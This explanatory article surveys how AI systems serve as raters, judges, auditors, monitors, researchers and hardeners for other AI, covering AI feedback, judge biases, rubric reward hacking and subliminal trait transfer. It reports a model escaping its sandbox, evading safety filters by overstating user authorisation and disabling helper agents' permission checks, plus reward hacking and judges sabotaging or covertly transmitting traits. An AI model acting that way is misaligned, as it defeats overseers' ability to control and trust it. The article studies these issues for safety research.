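# Roles of AI systems in alignment and oversight

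## Where AI systems can work in making other AI systems safe

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system behave as people intend, and giving it goals and values that lead to such behaviour. At first, people did nearly all of this work for large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They compared the models' answers, tried to provoke bad ones, read records of the models' use and ran experiments on them. AI systems now do part of each of these jobs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev et al., 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, reports that developers use AI to automate major parts of safety and oversight inside their own companies. It warns that human operators may struggle to understand and verify the resulting oversight.

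A role is a function that an AI system performs in training, testing, supervising, studying or securing AI systems. The model it works on is called the target model. A model can be the target in one case and perform a role in another. For example, Anthropic tested its model Claude Mythos 5.1 for bad behaviour before releasing it in September 2026, and the same model now powers an Anthropic product that looks for security flaws in software.

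### One model, from pretraining to its successor

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides a model's development into six stages: data collection, pretraining, post-training, integration into a usable system, release, and monitoring with updates. In practice the stages overlap, and research on one model feeds into the next model. Mythos 5.1 is a convenient example because Anthropic's release document, the *System Card* (2026), touches on most of these stages. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* presented its successor on November 9, 2026.

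A language model is a network of adjustable numbers called weights. During pretraining, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples through the network and adjusts the weights so that the model learns patterns in the data. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and produces a base model with broad knowledge but no consistent way of treating users. People used to do much of the data cleaning and labelling by hand. AI systems can now sort the documents, discard harmful ones and write new ones. Anthropic trained Mythos 5.1 partly on synthetic data, which is text that other models generated, and its filtering methods included automatic classification.

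Synthetic data, often used to make models more capable, can also help align them. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) added synthetic documents to an ordinary pretraining mix and found that the model entered later training with better dispositions, though its general abilities declined slightly. This supplemented the benefit of post-training. The role of preparing such data has no settled name. It is closest to the rater's role, described next, because both determine what the target model learns from.

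Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, and much of it uses reinforcement learning. The model produces an output, something scores it, and the training procedure adjusts the weights so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. A simple program can often score the answer to a mathematics problem or a piece of code, but no such program exists for helpfulness and honesty, so developers asked people to choose the better of two answers. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) reports that InstructGPT, an early assistant model, used about 20,000 hours of human feedback. Its training took less than 2% of the computing power that had gone into pretraining GPT-3, and people preferred the result to a pretrained model 100 times larger.

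An AI rater reads two answers and picks one, and its preference rating replaces a person's in training. Most companies that describe this practice have only partly replaced human raters. Anthropic, for instance, still uses crowd workers for what it calls preference selection, as well as for safety evaluation and adversarial testing.

Some outputs are too long or too technical for a person to rate well unaided. An AI system can work as a judge's assistant, supplying material for the judgement while a human makes the decision. OpenAI's example was a model that summarised books. Evaluators would have had to read the whole book to rate a summary, so the model also summarised the individual chapters, and they worked from those. This saves a great deal of reading, but the evaluator's judgement then depends on what the assistant included.

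Developers test a model before releasing it. Human testers traditionally wrote awkward questions and talked to the model at length to see what it would do. An auditor is an AI agent that does this instead. An agent here is an AI system that plans, takes many steps toward a goal with little human oversight, and acts on its surroundings, for example by running code or browsing the web. Developers build one by adding software that gives a model memory and tools. The auditor invents a situation, plays it out with the target model over many turns and looks for bad behaviour such as lying or helping with a crime. In its automated behavioural audit, Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 slightly worse overall than its sister model Claude Opus 5 and better than the earlier Mythos 5.

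Target models are now agents as well, and testing an agent requires a place for it to act. Developers use a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment in which an agent can run programs and make mistakes without affecting anything outside. But a sandbox is software and can have security flaws. During external testing of Mythos 5.1, one of Anthropic's partners saw the model exploit such a flaw to read files outside the sandbox. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity.

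Once people are using a model, an AI monitor can review what it does. People can also read transcripts and approve risky actions one at a time, but the volume soon becomes too much for them. When Anthropic monitored internal use of Mythos 5.1, it caught the model working around safety filters, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised, and very occasionally launching helper agents with their permission checks switched off. Such cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the reviewed outputs. At that rate, a person reading 1,000 random outputs would have less than a one in ten chance of finding one. Monitoring can also begin before release. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists automated monitoring during training and evaluation alongside monitoring of internal use.

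The developer uses what it learns from all this in research for the next model, and AI systems can do some of that research too. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, built agents that each worked on one known fault, such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each agent searched the literature, proposed a remedy, trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one chip and tried to improve its score on public safety tests. Chen and colleagues chose these faults because a fixed test can determine whether a remedy works. Much alignment research has no such test. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that in such research even agents that aren't trying to sabotage anything could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments, which could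 lead a developer to release a misaligned model.

The last role, the hardener, spans several stages. Hardening means making software, networks and training environments more difficult to break or exploit, and security engineers have traditionally done this work. It covers the sandbox that confines an agent, the servers that hold a model's weights and the training tasks a model might find a way to cheat on. Claude Security, an Anthropic product that runs on Mythos 5.1, scans code for vulnerabilities and suggests patches, which a human reviews. Casper and colleagues report that new AI models raised the number of real-world vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%.

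### Two ways of dividing the work

OpenAI's 2022 plan, by Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, had three parts: training AI systems on human feedback, training them to assist human evaluation, and training them to do alignment research. Each part gives AI systems more of the work. In the first, people judge a model's outputs and the model learns from their judgments. In the second, people still judge, but they need a model's help because the outputs are too hard for them to evaluate alone. In the third, AI systems do the research and people mostly review it. Leike, Schulman and Wu thought the third part was workable because they believed that evaluating alignment research is substantially easier than producing it.

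OpenAI's plan was about producing a good training signal, so it has no real place for roles that leave the target model's training alone, such as the auditor who tests a finished model, the monitor who watches it in use, and the hardener. OpenAI conceded part of this gap at the time, writing that the plan gave too little weight to robustness and to interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The omission is easier to understand given that the models of 2022, as OpenAI noted, were not independent agents out of the box, which left less for a monitor to watch. The plan only partly includes the rater, since its ratings come from people. It also uses "alignment research" for two quite different activities, running an experiment whose outcome a test can score and working out what the test ought to measure.

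Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes on AI risk, distinguishes empirical from conceptual alignment research in *Can we safely automate alignment research*. Empirical alignment research, in Carlsmith's terms, looks like normal science, which humanity has a good record of evaluating. Conceptual research is harder to evaluate because the main way to check it is for people to think about it, which Carlsmith considers a comparatively weak check.

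Owen Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, keeps both categories and adds a third:

- Empirical research is the design and execution of experiments relevant to alignment, with the aim already given.
- Conceptual research is theoretical or judgement-driven work on what the aim should be, how to reach it and how to measure it.
- Direct alignment work makes a particular AI system more aligned, including through its training data.

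Cotton-Barratt describes the difference between empirical and direct work as that between science and engineering. Less obviously, Cotton-Barratt counts the design of tests and metrics as conceptual work. Researchers currently design a test and run experiments with it in the same project, and the design is often the hardest part. But it is easy to imagine AI automating the experiments while people still struggle to decide what to measure. Since Cotton-Barratt wants to decide which kinds of automation deserve effort, it seems right to separate test design from experiments.

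Direct work is the broadest of the three. It includes AI ratings used for training, careful checks of training data and environments, and supervision of a model while it trains. It also includes a role not listed above, in which a model takes part in its own alignment. Cotton-Barratt cites the apparent self-alignment of Claude 3 Opus, an earlier Anthropic model, as an accidental case, and imagines a deliberate version in which an already fairly well-aligned system reflects on each change to itself. The model doing the work would then also be the model being aligned, so it is hard to see where an independent check would come from.

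Other roles do not fit the three categories well. A monitor that stops a released agent from deleting files makes the agent less dangerous but no more aligned. Casper and colleagues use a separate word, control, for watching a system after its creation and intervening where necessary. Auditing measures a particular system, so it is neither general science nor a change to that system. The hardener works on computers and software and may never touch the target model. The three categories also overlap. For example, the agents that Chen and colleagues built ran experiments, each of which consisted of training a model to behave better.

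The table shows where each role falls in both divisions. Cotton-Barratt explicitly places only some of the roles, and the other entries in the last column follow from the definitions.

| Role | The job as people did it | OpenAI's division | Cotton-Barratt's division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater | Choosing the better of two answers | Human feedback, with people as the raters | Direct work |
| Judge's assistant | Checking long or technical outputs unaided | Assisting human evaluation | Direct work, if the judgement feeds training |
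| Auditor | Probing a model before release | No clear place | No clear place |
| Monitor | Reading transcripts, approving actions | No clear place | Direct work during training; no clear place after release |
| Researcher | Proposing, running and interpreting studies | Alignment research | Empirical or conceptual research |
| Hardener | Finding and repairing security flaws | No clear place | No clear place |

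### What an error would cost, and how anyone would notice

Cotton-Barratt separates the types partly because subtle misalignment in the AI doing the work could cause very different amounts of damage in each. The potential damage also differs between roles, even roles of the same type. It is therefore useful to ask, for each role, how much harm an error or sabotage could do and how anyone would find out. Sabotage here means that the AI does the job badly while appearing to do it properly. Finding out depends on validation, which is evidence that the work is correct, gathered independently of the AI that did it. The answers to both questions are nearly opposite for a wrong preference rating and a wrong software patch.

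Suppose an AI rater compares 100,000 pairs of answers and gets 5,000 of them wrong. If the errors are random, they do little damage. With correct ratings counted as +1 and reversed ones as −1, the average signal drops from 1 to 0.9, which still favors the better answers. But if the 5,000 errors are all the cases in which a flattering answer competed with a blunt and accurate one, every rating on that kind of question is wrong, and the model learns to flatter. OpenAI warned in 2022 that AI assistance in evaluation could amplify even subtle biases in the assistant. The harm from a rating error therefore depends on whether it repeats, and an AI rater trying to sabotage training would have to make the same kind of error thousands of times.

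An AI rater's bias toward flattery is hard to detect. No single rating looks alarming, since reasonable people also disagree about which of two answers is better, and a wrong rating causes no obvious failure. The developer can have people rate a sample of the same pairs and compare the results. This works if the sample contains enough of the affected questions and the people like flattery less than the AI rater does. Otherwise, the bias may surface only when an auditor or user notices it in the finished model, and tracing it back to the ratings would then require a separate research project.

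If an AI hardener patches a sandbox but leaves an opening, an agent inside needs to find it only once, as Mythos 5.1 did with the flaw it exploited during testing. The harm depends on what the agent can then reach, which might be a few harmless files or the weights of an unreleased model. But an engineer can check the patch by reading the changed lines, repeating the original attack to confirm that it now fails, and running the program's existing tests, and can withdraw the patch if something goes wrong. These checks are much better at confirming that the known hole is closed than at showing that the patch has not opened another. A saboteur would presumably exploit that weakness, and withdrawing the patch does not undo any copying an intruder has already done.

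## AI feedback: models that rate answers for training

AI feedback consists of ratings, scores or corrections that one model produces for training another. Its first attraction was its low price. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) estimated in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback versus from human feedback) that labelling answers with a language model cost less than a tenth as much as paying people to do it. Repeated errors do far more damage than random ones, so a developer needs to know which mistakes a rater repeats, preferably before the model being trained has learned from them.

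### From a written standard to an updated model

The procedure begins with a written standard for the judge model, which grades the answers. The standard may be a general principle, such as "choose the less harmful answer", or a rubric, a list of criteria for one question. The target model writes two answers to the same prompt. The answers differ because a language model picks its words partly at random. The judge model receives the standard, the prompt and both answers, and chooses the answer that better meets the standard. Developers repeat this for many thousands of prompts.

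Developers can use the ratings to train the target model in two ways. Many train a reward model, a separate network that learns from the ratings to give any answer a numerical score, and use those scores in reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the target model on the rated pairs without a reward model, making the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. Both methods usually keep the target model close to its starting point, because a model that changes too much can write poor text that scores well. The updated model can write new answers for another round.

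A judge model's choice carries more information than the letter A or B. Before producing either letter the model assigns a probability to each, and a developer with access to these numbers can record whether the judge favoured A by 60% or by 95%. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for ranking things from pairwise comparisons, connects such probabilities to scores. If rA and rB are the scores of the two answers, then

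P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of 1 gives about 0.73. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to both doesn't change it.

Suppose a rater prefers answer A with probability 0.8 when A comes first and 0.6 when A comes second. The average is 0.7, which the formula converts to a score gap, rA − rB, of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. A developer who had asked only once would have recorded a gap of 1.39 or 0.41, depending on which answer came first. Training adjusts the reward model's weights until its gaps fit all the ratings as closely as possible, so this pair's gap will end up near 0.85 only if that is compatible with the ratings of other pairs. The gap measures how reliably A wins, not how much better A is, so a trivial difference, such as a spelling mistake in B that every rater notices, produces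 a large gap.

### Constitutional AI and what followed

Researchers at Anthropic were the first to train a model this way. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to train an assistant that would decline harmful requests, without using human labels to mark which answers were harmful. They wrote 16 principles, which they called a constitution.

In the first stage, a model answered prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, criticised its own answer using a randomly chosen principle, and rewrote it. Bai and colleagues trained a pretrained model on the rewritten answers. That model then produced pairs of new answers, and a feedback model chose between them in a multiple-choice question that included one of the principles. This gave 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness. Bai and colleagues trained the reward model on these and on 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness,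 so AI feedback replaced human feedback only for harmlessness. Crowdworkers who compared the finished models rated those trained on AI feedback as significantly more harmless than those trained on human feedback.

Drawing a random principle for each comparison made the reward model more robust than using one principle throughout. When the feedback model reasoned step by step before choosing, its probabilities were close to 0% or 100%, and the target model learned to give more extreme answers. Bai and colleagues therefore clamped these probabilities to between 40% and 60%, which in the Bradley-Terry formula limits the gap between the two responses' scores to about 0.41.

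Lee and colleagues at Google ran the first direct comparison of human and AI ratings for training. They trained some copies of a small model on human ratings and others on ratings from a larger model, PaLM 2 Large, then had people evaluate the results.

| Task | What people measured | Trained on human feedback | Trained on AI feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising | How often the model beat the version before reinforcement learning | 73% | 71% |
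| Helpful dialogue | The same | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless dialogue | Share of answers that were harmless (64% before) | 76% | 88% |

The differences on the first two tasks were not statistically significant, and people had no clear preference in head-to-head comparisons. AI feedback also worked when the rater was no larger than the model being trained.

Lee and colleagues then tried leaving out the reward model and having the judge score each answer from 1 to 10 during training. In 60% of comparisons, people preferred the resulting summaries to those from the standard procedure with a judge of the same size. A likely reason is that a reward model becomes less accurate as training proceeds, because it learns from answers that an early version of the target model wrote, and the new answers look less and less like them.

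Much current practice resembles this direct version. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how AI feedback grew from a substitute for human preference ratings into a way of rewarding models on tasks with no checkable answer. By August 2026, *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a study from the data company Scale AI and several universities, described training against rubrics as a standard method for such tasks. The judge marks each criterion in the rubric as met or unmet, and the reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. Suppose a rubric for a question about chest pain gives 5 points for advising emergency care, 3 for asking about medication and 2 for clear language. An answer that advises emergency care in clear language but doesn't ask about medication scores 0.7. The training algorithm is group relative policy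 optimisation (GRPO). The target model writes a group of answers to each prompt (16 in the experiments by Yang and colleagues), and training favours those that score above the group's average.

Rubrics are appealing because anyone can read the criteria and see what the model is supposed to learn. Some methods still use principles, including one reviewed by Yang and colleagues that breaks a constitution down into questions for the judge to check. Physicians wrote the rubrics for HealthBench, a widely used medical test, but writing one for every training prompt takes a great deal of expert time. Developers can now use AI to generate rubrics from sample answers, in which case AI both writes the criteria and judges whether answers meet them.

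Cost also affects the choice of judge. Yang and colleagues trained against GPT-4o-mini, which costs one-twentieth as much per word as the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6, because the judge has to grade every answer at every training step. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), also from Scale AI, reports that weak, cheap judges remain a common choice for the same reason. Both groups trained open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading commercial systems, so the effects they found may be larger or smaller in those systems.

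### Checking the ratings

The most common way to check AI ratings is to compare them with human ratings. Lee and colleagues' best rater matched human choices on 78% of summary pairs, while an earlier estimate of agreement between people was 73–77%. This comparison somewhat overstates the model's relative performance, because they tested it only on pairs where people had been confident. Agreement fell quickly as models got smaller, to 74% for a smaller version of PaLM 2 and 63% for the smallest.

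Mahmoud and colleagues compared judge models with a panel of three frontier models on each grading criterion. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel on 92% of criteria. GPT-4o-mini agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science. Qwen3-30B-A3B agreed on 62% in medicine, and nearly all its errors were giving credit where the panel gave none. The panel members matched human experts about as well as experts match one another, which is probably the most this kind of check can show.

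Agreement with people is a weak test of an AI rater wherever people make systematic mistakes. Suppose human raters choose wrongly on 20% of pairs because a confident tone misleads them. A rater that copied their mistakes would agree with them 100% of the time and so score higher than a perfect rater, which would agree with them only 80% of the time.

In earlier work, Anthropic asked crowdworkers simply to choose the more harmless answer. They often chose evasive replies such as "I can't answer that", and the models trained on those ratings became evasive. For *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers to prefer answers that explained the objection. The researchers suspect that this change lowered the scores of the models trained on the older human ratings, which would mean that part of AI feedback's apparent advantage came from better instructions.

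A single agreement figure can also hide differences in what judge models favor. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) warns that choosing a judge by its accuracy against human preferences can obscure its idiosyncrasies. High agreement may also mean that the raters barely distinguish between answers. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *aipsy-judge*, had three commercial models grade 3,000 chatbot messages from conversations about mental health, companionship and coaching. The judges agreed most on consistency of tone, with a coefficient of 0.81 out of 1, because they all gave nearly every message a 4 or a 5. They agreed least, at 0.24, on empathy, where a judge must tell real attention to the user from flattery.

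Tests with known answers avoid some of these problems. Bai and colleagues used 438 pairs of answers that researchers had ranked in advance. The first 221 had become too easy, as models chose correctly more than 90% of the time, so the researchers wrote 217 harder ones, including pairs in which an evasive answer should rank lower. Such a test can catch an error that most crowdworkers share. But it requires someone who knows the right answer, and it covers only the kinds of error its designers thought of. Known answers are scarce for judging research proposals, where experts often disagree.

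Developers can also swap the order of the two answers and ask the rater again. This needs no human judgement, but it only reveals whether the order affects the rating. The most convincing evidence of a rater's quality is the behaviour of the model trained on its ratings. Lee and colleagues compared two reward models for summarising, and the one that agreed with people 77.9% of the time produced a worse final model than the one that agreed 74.2% of the time. Measuring a rater's accuracy therefore can't replace training a model on its ratings and having people examine the result, although by then the model has already learned the rater's mistakes.

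### Order, length and self-preference

Judge models often favour an answer because of its position. When Lee and colleagues swapped the order of two summaries, the largest PaLM 2 model chose the same position both times in 18% of cases, and the smallest did so in 56%. In these cases, the largest model nearly always chose the summary shown first, while the smaller models nearly always chose the second.

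Newer judges still show position bias. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) tested four judges on 1,200 pairs each, in both orders. When the judges had to pick a winner, swapping the order reversed the verdict for 24% of pairs with GPT-OSS-120b and for 53% with DeepSeek-V3.1. A high rate may partly reflect near-random choices between similar answers, since random choice would reverse the verdict half the time. But random choice would not favour either position. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judge models, judges comparing English answers chose whichever answer came first in both orders in 18.9% of cases, and whichever came second in only 2.2%.

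The usual remedy is to ask the judge to compare the answers in both orders and average the results, as in the worked example above. This keeps the advantage of position out of the training signal, but it doubles the number of comparisons and doesn't help an indecisive judge choose better. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), swapping the order even lowered accuracy by 6.5 to 11.1 percentage points for three judges on a set of adversarial pairs. Step-by-step reasoning was the best single fix on the same test set for Claude, GPT-4o and Llama, and Claude reached 87% accuracy with it. Lee and colleagues had found a much smaller benefit from reasoning on summaries, about 1.5 points.

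A preference for longer answers is another common bias. When human annotators in *PRIMEAPE* called two answers equally good and the judge did not, the judge picked the longer one 68.7% of the time, ranging from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish. In *Judging the Judges*, three of five judges preferred answers padded with extra text, but GPT-4o was close to neutral and Claude slightly preferred the shorter version. Automatically penalising length would therefore make some judges worse. In training, the target model controls how long its answers are, so even a slight preference for length consistently rewards it for writing more.

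Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own output, is harder to establish because the judge's own answers may really be better. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) compared how ten judges scored their own answers and those of others. The raw difference ranged from +1.09 for Kimi K2.6 to −0.90 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The apparent self-preference disappeared after controls for other differences between the answers.

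*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes a stricter measurement of self-preference, using questions that the judge got wrong. It compares how often the judge votes for its own wrong answer with how often it votes for a wrong answer from a similarly capable model. Only the excess counts as self-preference, since a judge that can't solve a problem will misjudge any model's answers to it.

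Keeman and Keeman report one of the larger self-preference effects. On a scale from 0 to 5, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave its own messages an average of 4.14, while the other two judges gave them 3.16. Keeman and Keeman call the difference of 0.99 (before rounding) a self-preference premium. But Gemini was the most lenient judge overall. It averaged about 0.7 above the other two across all messages, so only about 0.3 of the difference is specific to its own. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the harshest judge, scored its own messages 0.12 below the other judges, but it scored about 0.6 below them across all messages. Relative to its usual scoring, it therefore favored its own messages by about 0.5.

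How much self-preference matters for training is also debatable. The two answers a judge compares usually come from the same target model, so a blanket preference for that model's writing favors neither. A preference for familiar text is more worrying. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites research linking self-preference to how predictable the judge finds a text. A judge that prefers predictable text would reward the target model's most typical answers and gradually make the model's output less varied.

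Combining several judges can correct these biases if the judges' errors are independent. Keeman and Keeman describe a case where they were not. On the 173 messages that a psychologist had also rated, Gemini scored the handling of crises 1.89 points higher than the psychologist did. Even if the other two judges had matched the psychologist exactly, the average of all three would have been about 0.6 too high. Gemini marked 9.7% of the crisis messages as failures, while Claude marked 30.8%. Instead of averaging the judges, Keeman and Keeman trained a small open model on scores corrected toward the psychologist's. Its agreement with the corrected scores rose from 0.64 to 0.75, and it caught 92% of crises. These figures depend on the ratings of one psychologist, who also helped design the test.

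A few careful human ratings can be combined with many cheap AI ones. A statistical review, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), describes methods with mathematical guarantees that use good human data to correct biased AI ratings. But when Lee and colleagues simply combined the two kinds of feedback, they saw no improvement over human feedback alone.

### When the target model learns to satisfy the judge

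A judge's bias does limited damage when the judge only grades finished work. In training, however, the target model produces millions of answers and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scores well, so it can find weaknesses in the judge that nobody knew about. Raising a score without improving what it was meant to measure is called reward hacking. In an early case, Bai and colleagues found that when they trained too long against their reward model, the assistant began adding stock reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to its answers to most harmful prompts.

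Yang and colleagues describe a pattern that Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied in 2023, in which the reward model's score keeps rising during training while true quality rises and then falls. Yang and colleagues found the same pattern with rubrics. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and every 20 steps they had Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge, grade the model's answers to a separate set of questions. Both scores rose at first. The score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the score from GPT-4o-mini climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by 22 points from its peak. Claude can also misjudge answers, but a constant bias in either judge could not make one score fall while the other rose.

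Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria for which the model had just begun to receive credit and measured the share that all three members of their panel rejected. That share grew from 39% to 65% in medicine with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. The stronger judge made about one-seventh as many mistakes, though the two judges made the same kinds in similar proportions. Both gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, treated something unstated as stated, and accepted a related topic in place of the specific claim.

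A stronger judge can't make up for a bad rubric. After training with the stronger judge, the three models on the panel preferred the trained model's medical answers on 85.8% of prompts when they followed the rubric. When they compared the answers overall without it, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. A developer who looked only at the rubric score would therefore have seen a clear success. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted material. Rubric writers can easily list what a good answer should include, but it is nearly impossible for them to list every way it could mislead. AI models made both comparisons, so the results don't establish which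 answers doctors would prefer.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) studies judges with deliberately planted biases, because nobody knows all of a judge's biases in ordinary training. The researchers added a bonus of 0.5 to the judge's score whenever an answer contained a chosen feature: certain words, a blessing, self-praise or a particular format. A small model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings, starting between step 68 and step 478. It tended to start sooner when the feature already correlated with good answers, and a human reader would presumably be slowest to notice the exploitation in those cases.

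On HealthBench, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training with an unbiased judge, and 36.1 after training with the judge that rewarded self-praise. Some of the other affected models declined little on Arena-Hard, a general test graded by a language model. Wang and colleagues suggest that the grader may have the same biases that the models had learned to exploit.

Researchers have tried to intervene at several points. The penalty for drifting from the starting model, described above, is standard. Other methods train several reward models instead of one. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubric before training begins, on the grounds that later fixes leave those faults in place. A stronger judge clearly helps but is more expensive.

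Yang and colleagues propose a less resource-intensive method, Rubric Dropout, which ignores a random 30–50% of the criteria at each training step so that no single trick earns a reward every time. Some rubrics contain several criteria for the same thing, and one of these duplicates will often survive. For example, if three duplicates each have a 50% chance of removal, all three are dropped only one time in eight. A variant therefore groups similar criteria and drops them as a block. On science questions, dropping about half of the criteria raised the stronger judge's late-training score from 50.4% to 57.4%. On medical questions, the gain was only two points. The science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without the method, so Rubric Dropout slows reward hacking but does not prevent it.

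Another option is to stop training in time. This is hard because the training judge's score rises almost to the end and gives no warning. Mahmoud and colleagues have the target model write answers with the rubric in view, then measure how likely it would be to write the same answers without it. The difference in likelihood shrinks as the model learns the rubric's criteria. In all four of their main runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of when the panel's score did. The method is one of the more practical suggestions because it needs no second judge, though it can't detect whether the rubric itself rewards the wrong thing.

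### Traits that pass through unrelated data

If an AI judge rates flattery highly, a model trained on its ratings can learn to flatter, and a careful reader of the ratings could see why. Research on subliminal learning, an effect Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, suggests that a trait can also pass from one model to another less visibly, through data that seems unrelated to it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats, have it continue sequences of random numbers, and discard any output that contains anything other than numbers. They then train a "student" model on the numbers alone and ask it to name its favourite animal. The student sometimes answers "cat".

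Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and for some animals in a small open model. One proposed explanation is that a model's outputs are entangled, so anything that makes it more likely to write "cat" also makes it slightly more likely to write certain numbers. Training the student on those numbers would then make it more likely to write "cat".

Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is fragile. Like Cloud and colleagues with their open models, they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the model's original weights unchanged. In one of their experiments, the student's rate of mentioning wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% with a medium-sized add-on, but only to 22% with a much larger one. The effect vanished when they trained all of the model's weights, and largely vanished when the background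 instructions accompanying the question differed from those used in training. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, likewise found that the effect is typically absent when all the weights change, and that methods which restrict how much a model can change strengthen it.

Other results suggest that subliminal learning is not limited to one training method. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) altered the teacher more directly than by instructions and found reliable transfer without low-rank adaptation. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) trained all the weights of a very small model and also found transfer. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a 35-billion-parameter model became considerably better at counting letters after training on a skilled teacher's answers to unrelated questions. The effect seems real but sensitive to conditions that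 researchers do not yet fully understand.

All these students trained on text that the teacher had written. An AI rater writes nothing that the target model reads, and a single preference contains just one bit of information. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether preferences can still pass a judge's trait to a student, using two copies of the same 7-billion-parameter model. A neutral student wrote five number sequences for each prompt. The researchers calculated how much more probable each sequence became under the judge when they told the judge that it loved a certain animal. They labelled the sequence with the highest result as preferred and the one with the lowest as rejected, then trained the student on the pairs. With DPO, the student's preference for cats rose by 5.5 points on their measure, and fell by 7.9 points when they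 reversed the labels. The effect was also clear for lions, but weak for pandas.

Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, came closer to current training practice. They used GRPO, in which the student learns only from scores on its own outputs, and ran paired experiments that differed only in which animal the judge favoured. Of 48 settings, 17 showed a statistically reliable shift toward the judge's animal. Most shifts were tiny, with a typical one changing the relative probability of the two animals' names by about 7%. The animal the student actually named changed in only two settings. When Kim and Choi removed the part of the reward on which the two judges differed, the transfer disappeared.

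They repeated the experiment with judges that favored rude, harsh or persuasive answers, preferences that matter more for safety than a preference for elephants. By the end of training, the student had moved toward the judge's preference in four of 12 settings and away from it in two. Some of these changes appeared in the student's own answers, even though it had trained only on invented syllables or numbers.

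In both studies the judge's score was the probability it assigned to a text, whereas an ordinary judge states a choice or marks criteria. Such a score probably carries far more information about the judge's hidden tendencies than a verdict on whether an answer recommended emergency care. The models were also small, and the tasks gave the judge nothing meaningful to evaluate. No one has yet shown that ordinary ratings can accidentally transfer serious misalignment. However, a judge that was trying to pass on a trait could choose its ratings for that purpose.

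Reading the training data and removing suspicious examples offers little protection against a misaligned teacher model. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), such a teacher guided the training of an aligned student model on the student's own answers. Filtering out 15–20% of the samples did not change how misaligned the student became.

Changing the judge looks more promising. Kim and Choi detected no transfer in any setting when the judge came from a different model family, or when it was a larger model of either family. The judges still had detectable preferences, but the answers they favoured did not push the target model in the same direction. This does not guarantee that changing the judge will prevent transfer, because *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* found that transfer through text does not require the two models to share their initial weights,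 training data, size or architecture. A judge from another family may also share ordinary errors with the target model. Kim and Choi suggest also measuring, before training starts, whether the answers a judge favours would move the target model toward the judge's trait. In their experiments this measure predicted transfer moderately well, but the developer has to know which trait to look for.

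## Helping people judge: critiques, debate and breaking tasks into parts

An AI rater's mistakes directly affect the target model's training. When a person judges the work and an AI system only helps, the person can catch some of the AI's mistakes, as long as its help is easier to check than the original work. Confirming a reported bug, for example, usually takes less time than finding it. Scalable oversight relies on this difference to let people supervise work they could not reliably judge unaided. The help may be a written critique, a debate between two models, or a division of the work into parts that a person can manage.

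### Written critiques

A critique model receives a question and an answer and writes a comment on what is wrong with the answer. A person checks the comment against the answer before judging the answer. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained such models at OpenAI on human-written critiques. The answers were summaries of one aspect of a passage. In a representative example, a summary set a story about a king called Steve in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the story takes place in a video game.

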